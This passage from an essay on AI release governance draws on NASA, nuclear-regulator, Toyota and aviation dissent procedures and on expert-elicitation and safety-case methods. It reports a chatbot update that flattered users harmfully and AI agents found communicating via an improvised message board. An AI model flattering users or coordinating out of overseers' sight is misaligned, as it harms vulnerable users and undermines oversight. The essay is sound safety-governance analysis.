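NASA's investigation report, released on 19 February 2026, gives a much worse picture. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its finding that technical authorities and others felt managers had undervalued or ignored them. Senior officials had to intervene to make sure engineers analysed more data before the final decision. Many people thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds early, and one witness recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" Some also felt that the burden was on NASA to show the capsule was unsafe, as the shuttle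 engineers had felt in their case.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The panel had observed formal reviews and talked to senior leaders, while the investigators drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. A procedure can give dissenters a hearing with senior leaders and still be miserable to use. The panel also became more critical. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports the panel's December 2025 finding that it had long been unclear who owned the risk and who could decide.

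The process worked in August 2024, in the sense that doubts nobody could quantify led to more analysis and then to the safer choice. But the doubters had unusual advantages, because a second spacecraft was available, the astronauts had already completed the tasks that required them to be aboard Starliner, and the station could house them for months.

The same process had not stopped the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the cause. The panel could not tell how NASA came to waive a safety requirement for the crew module's thrusters, apparently without the right data. One of those thrusters later failed on the way home. If NASA followed its own rules, the technical authorities had agreed to these risks, so their separate funding was not enough protection.

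As far as outsiders can see, Formal Dissent did not play much of a part either. The Space Review reported that rumours of dissents circulated that August, but that officials said there was nothing to dissent from yet.

NASA didn't declare a mishap soon after the Starliner capsule docked, even though the costs were more than 100 times the threshold for the most serious category. In Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), Jared Isaacman, the current Administrator, attributes this to concern for the programme's reputation. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA instead let the programme investigate itself at first. An AI company faces a similar temptation if the team that wants to launch a model also decides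 whether a bad result is serious enough for an independent review. It would be safer to have a trigger for review that doesn't need that team's consent.

NASA has since changed the chain of authority. In May 2026 Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, also became chief engineer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). A dissenting engineer may now have to appeal to the same person at two levels. But the heads of the spaceflight programmes no longer report to him, so he may find it easier to oppose them.

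An AI company could give a small group the same separate budget and reporting line, and require its agreement before a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither that independence nor the power to withhold agreement. The main drawback is delay. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, admitted that hearing everyone out meant "we don't move very fast". The Starliner decision took more than two months. A company reviewing a chatbot update could limit the process to a few days, since users can keep the old version in the meantime.

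### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power stations. According to a history in NRC documents, it created its Differing Professional Opinion programme in about 1976, apparently because some staff had been raising technical concerns in public. Under NRC rules, both employees and contractors can use the programme to challenge an established position on a technical, legal or policy issue.

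The objector submits a written, reasoned argument, which doesn't have to prove that an accident will happen. A panel of people who did not work on the original decision, usually including someone the objector proposed, reviews the argument, and a senior manager then decides. The objector can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The original decision normally stands during this process, which can be slow. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running for those 14 months. That may have been right, since the reviewers found no immediate danger, but an AI company might replace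 a model several times in that period.

A second channel, the non-concurrence process, fits a model release better. It lets an employee who helps write or review a document formally disagree with it before it is final. The NRC says the aim is to make sure that others hear, understand and consider the employee's view. Anthropic's staff feedback on Risk Reports is similar, except that nobody has to answer it. A company could attach each unresolved objection to the launch document, with a written reply from the person approving the launch.

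Many NRC staff have had little confidence in either channel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 per cent of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through the Differing Professional Opinion programme and 53 per cent said their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. It also quotes a focus group member who described an unwritten policy that "you will not — not concur".

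People who had used the Differing Professional Opinion programme were also unhappy. Utility Dive reports that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of them, part of an internal study, felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and someone who has lost an argument may blame it for a promotion she would have missed anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists is also a long-standing critic of the agency. But Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, points out that the study's author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both programmes for many years, so she was unlikely to have been looking for faults.

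These figures don't show how many real concerns went unreported. The NRC (2014) said that an informal conversation settles the vast majority of disagreements, and staff who can talk to their managers may never need a formal channel. The agency has also assessed its programmes publicly, which AI companies rarely do. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes a project the agency began in March 2018 to improve both channels. Yet when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners and staff in June 2025, one of the four sessions was partly about improving the same channels.

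The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but it doesn't have to make a profit, and its staff have the job protections of federal employees. If they still fear that dissent will hurt their careers, testers at a company with a launch date and no such protections will probably be at least as cautious about dissenting.

### Toyota's andon cord

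On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a fault, or can't finish a task in time, pulls a cord that lights a signal lamp, called an *andon*, above her station. A team leader comes to look. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that station. If the worker and leader have solved the problem by then, the leader cancels the signal. Otherwise that section of the line stops.

An assembly-line worker doesn't have to prove anything before she pulls the cord. The team leader can overrule her, but only after coming to the car. Most pulls cause little disruption. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina found that only about one pull in twelve stopped the line. Plants can record where and how often workers call for help, and managers look for the underlying causes of recurring problems.

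Installing the cord is much easier than getting workers to pull it. In 2007 the BBC's Steve Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it about twice a week. He blamed a long history of distrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants built different vehicles, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is very unlikely that Ford's workers were finding a thousand times fewer problems.

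If testers had a similar cord, pulling it would require someone with authority over the launch to use the model with the tester, perhaps within a day. Preparations could continue until the next fixed point, such as the start of an A/B test or the move from 1 per cent of users to all of them, and the release would pause there only if the two had not resolved the tester's concern. HH's testers would then have had to persuade someone who had seen the flattery rather than only heard that the model was "off".

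A line worker repeats the same task all day and soon finds out whether a part fits, so she has the regular cues and prompt feedback that make intuition reliable. A tester judging whether a model will be bad for lonely people has neither, which makes the comparison imperfect. The tester's signal should still bring help as quickly as the line worker's, but it should carry less weight if nobody can find the fault.

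### Training junior pilots to challenge the captain

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 began its take-off from Washington in a snowstorm. Ice had blocked the engines' pressure sensors, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer said more than once that something didn't seem right, then said that maybe it was right. The captain told him the readings were fine and continued the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

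Crashes like this led airlines to adopt *crew resource management*, which teaches crews to share information and question one another. The idea took shape at a NASA workshop in 1979, and United Airlines began a full programme in 1981. Instructors teach junior crew to state what they have seen, say why it worries them, propose an action, and speak more forcefully if the captain doesn't respond. They also teach captains to invite and answer challenges.

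By law, an airline captain has the final say, but many airlines let either pilot call for a "go-around", in which the aircraft breaks off its landing and tries again. The pilot at the controls must comply, and the crew can discuss the reasons once they are safely back in the air. A cockpit voice recorder captures the exchange, but investigators normally listen to it only after something has gone wrong.

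America's National Transportation Safety Board had good reason to recommend such training. It reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part, and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's mistakes. This doesn't show how often a challenge would have prevented the accident, or how often crews on safe flights failed in the same way.

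The training seems to change behaviour. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and often worked together better afterwards, especially in simulators. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a moderate effect on knowledge. Neither review could establish that the training had reduced accidents. Crashes are too rare for an airline to compare accident rates before and after the training, and aircraft and warning systems were improving over the same period.

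An AI company could adopt this training cheaply. A tester who says "it feels off" could learn to say, "It praised three bad business plans. I'm worried it will do this to everyone, and I'd like a day to compare it with the old version." Executives would need the training just as much, because they could hear a warning and dismiss it, as the Air Florida captain did.

But first officers have two advantages over testers. A captain who ignores a good warning may die along with the first officer, while an executive who launches a harmful chatbot is usually in no physical danger. And at most large American airlines, pay and promotion depend mainly on length of service, so a captain who resents a challenge can do little to harm the first officer's career.

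### Deference to expertise

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2001) identifies five habits that may explain why high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, have so few disasters despite doing dangerous work. One is *deference to expertise*. Decisions normally follow the chain of command, but when something unexpected happens, they move to whoever knows most about that problem, whatever their rank.

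In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported that on the American aircraft carriers they studied, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flights without asking a superior if he saw a danger. His officers might later criticise his judgement, but they would not punish him for being wrong. This power goes further than NASA's Formal Dissent because flights stop before the objection is argued, but it is narrower than a veto because the officers can restart flights once they have checked the deck.

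Critics object that researchers chose these organisations for their good records and then looked for habits they shared. Such a study would miss any organisations that had the same habits but still suffered disasters. Good records may also be partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined America's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of near misses. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that researchers never settled on a clear test for which organisations count as highly reliable.

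This criticism weakens the claim that deference to expertise *causes* safety, but not the observations from the flight deck. Deference also requires people to be able to tell who the expert is. A sailor who sees a loose tool near a jet engine plainly knows something that the officer on the bridge doesn't. When OpenAI's staff found AI agents communicating through an improvised message board, nobody seems to have known enough to recognise the danger, so there was no obvious person to defer to.

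### The price of a false stop

These procedures ask for less evidence when a stop is short and easy to reverse.

| Procedure | Cost of a false alarm | Time to a first answer | What protects the objector's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | Delay to a mission | Days to months | Separate funding and managers |
| NRC's Differing Professional Opinions | Mostly staff time | Months | Agency rules against reprisals |
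| Toyota's andon cord | Usually seconds of a leader's time | Under a minute or so | Managers who treat a pull as routine |
| Airline go-around | Fuel and a few minutes | Seconds | Promotion by length of service |

A short pause needs less evidence to justify it than a long one. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right and that a pause would lead the company to prevent the harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the loss from the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*H*. Suppose a bad launch would do 50 times as much damage as a day's delay. A one-day pause is then worthwhile if *p* is above 2 per cent. A 30-day pause that does 30 times as much damage as a one-day pause is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60 per cent. An unexplained warning from a good tester could easily meet the lower threshold but would rarely meet the higher one.

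A company could let any experienced tester pause a release for a day without proof, but require better evidence or an independent person's agreement to extend the pause. A model that anyone can download would justify longer pauses, because the company can't recall it.

A stronger power is more likely to attract people who want to control it. Leaders could appoint a compliant technical authority, or a tester who opposes all new models could object to every release. Keeping the pause short limits what an obstructive tester can do, but to guard against a compliant authority, the board would have to control the appointment, pay and removal of whoever can extend a pause.

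The NRC surveys and Ford's two pulls a week suggest that testers with the power to pause a release are more likely to use it too rarely than too often. A company could publish how often its testers paused a release and what it found each time. If they paused none of 20 releases, the board should ask them why before concluding that all 20 models were fine.

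## Turning practitioner judgement into evidence for a decision

To decide how long to pause a launch, a company needs some idea of how likely a tester's warning is to be right, and a warning like "it feels off" doesn't include a probability. People who study volcanoes, nuclear plants and coral reefs also often have to act on expert opinion, and they have developed ways to turn it into numbers that someone can check.

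### Private estimates, then discussion

*Structured expert elicitation* means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one such procedure, which grew from the Australian government's need for better decisions about biosecurity. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates, and the experts discuss the evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically, so the experts never have to agree.

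For a quantity, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from fixing on their best guess and adding a little on either side. If an expert says she is 70 per cent confident in each of her ranges for ten similar questions, about seven of them should contain the truth.

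A release committee could use the same steps with its testers. It could replace a question that is too vague to score, such as "Is this model sycophantic?", with "If 100 users each describe a bad business plan, how many of the plans will the model praise?" A tester who can't explain her unease may still be able to answer the second question. Collecting answers privately can also reveal disagreement that people don't voice in a meeting. When a NASA manager asked the teleconference before the Challenger launch whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. A round of written estimates might have shown him who disagreed.

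*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the protocol in which 58 experts predicted 13 facts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both. A few people did better than their group, but their credentials would not have identified them beforehand.

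The full procedure is slow. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and questioning one group takes another two to six weeks. A company could prepare its questions once and reuse them for each update, since it worries about mostly the same faults each time.

### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging testers' estimates gives the worst tester as much influence as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. These "seed" questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one she thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

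The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. If *s* is the share of true values that lands in a bin, *p* the share that should, and *N* the number of questions, the analyst calculates *T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summed over the four bins. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that large by chance.

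Suppose there are ten questions. One expert's ranges miss the true value six times, three times on each side, and the other four values split evenly around her medians. Her accuracy score is about 0.002. Another expert's ranges miss once, on the high side, with five values just below her medians and four just above. Her accuracy score is about 0.68. But she could have achieved this by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually drops anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

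Performance weighting has a fairly good record. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using most of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, looked at 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. About three-quarters of the experts did badly enough that a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

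The differences between experts reflect lasting skill, not just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. However, a company probably can't identify the skilled experts by job title. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

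The psychologists Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether performance weighting does any good, and a reply under the same title objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method performs on new questions, found that it did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could have been chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke answer that both analyses were biased against performance weighting because they removed one question at a time.

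The evidence for Cooke's method is also partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the method beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies when success was measured with the same formula that set the weights. The 2020 study partly answers this by measuring how far each forecast was from the truth, which the formula doesn't use. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's method did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' full ranges, and the weighting reduced errors by only about another tenth.

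A company with little time should therefore start by asking its testers for ranges. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The right answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their full ranges gave a median close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in single-number forecasts are so uneven that averaging more of them may not make the result any more stable. The company can weight the testers' judgements later. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, found that weighting can improve pooled judgements but is not guaranteed to.

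### Expert panels on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods for AI, mostly to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop based on the IDEA steps. Cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each exercise, they estimated the chance that a criminal gang would succeed in creating malware if it used a language model that could solve that exercise but none of the harder ones. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated the chance without a model at 25 per cent.

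The experts thought the models of the time raised this to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. Only seven experts answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two for misunderstanding what they were estimating, and averaged the answers without first testing anyone's calibration.

The experts' disagreements are more useful than the averages. Two groups of experts saw the same material and reached different conclusions. One group thought a model that could solve difficult exercises would greatly help gangs with limited skills. The other thought tidy exercises reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Nobody disputed what the model could do on the benchmark. A launch committee can have the same argument about a good evaluation score, and a second, better score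 won't settle it.

Later projects have kept the format and made it more demanding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires a written rationale with each first estimate, so a reader can see why an expert chose a number. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries to reduce the labour by replacing the panel with language models. That may work for questions that depend on published knowledge, but a release committee wants to draw on the experience of someone who has spent three days talking to the new model, and a simulated expert does not have that experience.

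### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a company knows that 5 per cent of its updates have a serious fault, meaning that they flatter users enough to harm some of them. Faulty updates draw objections from at least two of its five testers 60 per cent of the time, and sound updates do so 10 per cent of the time. Two testers have just objected to a new update.

Out of 1,000 updates, 50 would be faulty, and the testers would object to 30 of them. They would also object to 95 of the 950 sound ones. That makes 125 objections, of which 30 are right, so the chance that this update is faulty is 24 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the ratio of the two objection rates, 60/10, gives odds of 6 to 19.

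Suppose a week's delay would do 1 unit of harm but would let the company find and fix the fault, avoiding 10 units of harm. The company should hold the launch if the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. At 24 per cent it should hold, even though the testers are probably wrong.

Suppose A/B tests then show that users prefer the new version. Because people enjoy flattery, they prefer 90 per cent of the faulty, flattering updates and 60 per cent of the sound ones. Of the 125 updates that drew objections, users would therefore prefer 27 of the 30 faulty ones and 57 of the 95 sound ones. The chance that the new version is faulty rises to 27 in 84, or about 32 per cent. In this example the good result supports the testers, although in the launch meeting it would look like a reason to overrule them.

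The last step assumes that the two signals are independent once we know whether the model is faulty, which might not be true. An extremely flattering model is likely to both alarm testers and please users, while a mildly flattering one may do neither. If the testers had seen the A/B results before they objected, the company could also be counting the same evidence twice.

The result depends on how often the testers object to sound updates. If they object to half of them, the 30 correct objections come with 475 false ones. An objection alone then implies only about a 6 per cent chance that the update is unsound, so the company should launch. Even a favourable A/B result would raise that chance only to about 9 per cent. With no A/B result and the other numbers unchanged, the decision changes if the testers object to fewer than about 28 per cent of sound updates.

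A company that invites objections learns something even when none arrive, provided that its testers feel free to object. If fewer than two testers object, the chance of a fault drops from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

OpenAI had the same kinds of evidence when it launched HH, but none of the rates are public, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real decision.

### Keeping a record of flags

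A company can learn its own rates only by keeping records. Each time a tester uses a version, she would record the date, the version and whether she has a concern, before she sees any test scores or hears what her colleagues think. Entries of "no concern" matter as much as the others, because without them the company can't work out how often she objects to sound models.

If she does object, she would add a checkable prediction with a probability and a deadline. For example, she might give a 70 per cent chance that reviewers will find excessive praise in more than 5 per cent of a random sample of conversations within a month. Somebody with no stake in the launch would later check the sample and record the result.

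The Brier score, which weather and political forecasters use, is a simple way to grade a tester's predictions. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A tester does best on average by stating the probability she believes. But if she could lose her job over a poor score, her safest course is to make no predictions.

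Sample size is the most obvious difficulty. If a company releases 20 updates and 5 per cent are faulty, it will have only one faulty update, and it can't estimate a detection rate of 60 per cent from one case. It can estimate the false-alarm rate slightly better. If the testers objected to two of the 19 sound updates, the best estimate is about 11 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 33 per cent. In the invented example, the decision changes at a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent, which falls within that range, so 19 sound updates would not be enough to settle it.

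Companies can get more data by scoring testers' smaller judgements. OpenAI made many candidate versions before it chose HH, and testers could record their views on each. Testers could also predict the results of evaluations that engineers have run but not yet shown them, which gives a company as many seed questions as it wants, with answers the same day. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues advise that seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real questions and be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. A tester who predicts evaluation scores well could still be poor at predicting harm to users, so this record is weaker evidence for her judgements about harm.

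Errors that people share are harder to see. Suppose a separate group of testers also objects to the update. Under the invented rates, the chance of a fault rises from 24 to about 65 per cent if the group's judgement is independent and equally reliable, but stays at 24 per cent if its members are only repeating what they read on Slack. Collecting private views first makes independence more likely, though it can't help if both groups learned the same mistaken idea of good writing.

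A tester's errors can also be related across questions. Twenty predictions about one model all depend on what that model is like, so a tester who misjudges it once may get most of them wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related questions can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. By its main estimates, the 18 to 21 related questions used in three studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts failed under the standard score, when only 5 per cent should have. A company that drops testers after one bad month could therefore easily lose good ones.

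A tester's warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If engineers fix the model in response, a record that omits the fix will make the warning look like a false alarm. Testers will therefore look less accurate at companies that act on more of their warnings. The record is biased even if nobody fixes anything, because managers are most likely to override the objections they find weakest, and only the objections they override are tested by public release.

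To avoid this, the company can keep the version that drew the objection and test it after the repaired one launches, using conversations that reviewers grade without knowing which version produced them. This works for flattery but less well for harms that appear only after months of use, and no company should release a model it suspects could help people make weapons just to find out whether a tester was right. Flags about such harms have to stay in the record as unresolved.

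### Doubts inside a safety case

Even if a company has no useful rates when it has to decide, it can still keep each doubt linked to the claim it calls into question. It can do this with safety cases, the structured safety arguments that OpenAI is working towards for its frontier training runs.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument, such as a gap in the reasoning or a test that doesn't measure what the argument needs. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that an update flatters users no more than the previous version, supported by good A/B results and clean evaluations. A tester's defeater could be that the model praised three bad plans and that none of the evaluations measures flattery. If the case includes the claim that hands-on testing found no problems, even a tester's report that the model "feels off" is a direct counterexample.

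*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an approach in which the safety team must either refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported. The company must therefore answer a tester's objection or take responsibility for going ahead without an answer, even if she hasn't proved the model dangerous.

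*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts real examples of defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, into seven categories and finds that the search for them has no settled structure. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) adds that people describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers find them hard to assess, and it proposes a standard record for each one. A standard record would help a committee compare doubts, but it should leave room for a doubt that the tester can't yet classify.

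A safety case can also become a substitute for thinking about safety. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why it missed the danger. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who produced it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork and box-ticking.

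Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the safety case came to more than £3 million, and that the document gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the real risks. The people who wrote the safety case set out to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it wasn't. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard this kind of confirmation bias as one of the more credible objections to safety cases in general.

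Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, although that is easier to say after an investigation has located the fault. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a lack of input from operators among the common failings of safety cases and suggested renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind writers to look for risks. An AI company could get this input by asking testers and the staff who monitor live use to write defeaters themselves. If the launch team writes them, it will tend to choose doubts it already knows how to answer.

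### Three rules for a flag

The company still has to decide what a flag obliges it to do. The weakest rule is that whoever approves the launch must consider the flag. This takes a few minutes and doesn't delay the launch, but it is very easy to satisfy because the committee only has to record that it discussed the testers' concerns. A manager can also soften the flag before it reaches the meeting, as may have happened to the word "sycophancy" in April 2025. By OpenAI's own account, it weighed the testers' subjective impressions before launching HH, which would have satisfied this rule. Testers can abuse the rule too, by raising so many small concerns that nobody reads them, but this does little damage because a flag can't stop a launch.

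A stricter rule would require the approver to answer each flag from a tester in writing before the launch. A serious flag would take perhaps an hour of a senior person's time, plus any testing needed for a sensible reply. The approver would have to give a reason, and the tester could see whether the approver had understood her concern. Companies will be tempted to use stock replies, such as a promise to monitor the issue after release. They may also let lawyers draft the answers, because a court could later read them. A tester who wants to slow a launch could split one complaint into ten, so the company would need to let the approver answer related flags together.

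Approvers are less tempted to give stock replies if they also have to make a prediction. If a tester puts the chance of serious flattery at 40 per cent and the executive puts it at 3 per cent, the company can score both predictions a month later. Over time it would learn whose judgement to trust, and the executive would risk as much embarrassment for being confident as the tester does for having doubts.

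The strongest rule holds the launch until somebody resolves the flag. It gives the tester time to find evidence and gives everyone else a reason to help her. But most flags will be false alarms, even with good testers, and each one makes users wait longer for the model. Some vague doubts may be impossible to test, and then the hold becomes a permanent veto. Testers who oppose a launch on other grounds could raise such doubts deliberately to block it. The company can also get around the rule by pressing a tester to withdraw her flag, relabelling flags as "comments", declaring a problem resolved after a token fix, or no longer giving new models to the people who object most.

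A time limit keeps a hold from becoming a permanent veto, and the invented example suggests how to set one. With a 24 per cent chance of a fault and a harm of 10 units, a successful hold is worth 2.4 units on average. If each week of delay costs 1 unit, the company should be willing to wait a little over two weeks for an answer. If the flags came from testers who object to half of all sound models, the hold would be worth about 0.6 units, which would justify a wait of about four days. A much larger harm would justify a longer wait on the same evidence. When the time runs out, someone other than the head of the product should decide whether the company has resolved the flag or is launching with the doubt still open, and record that decision.
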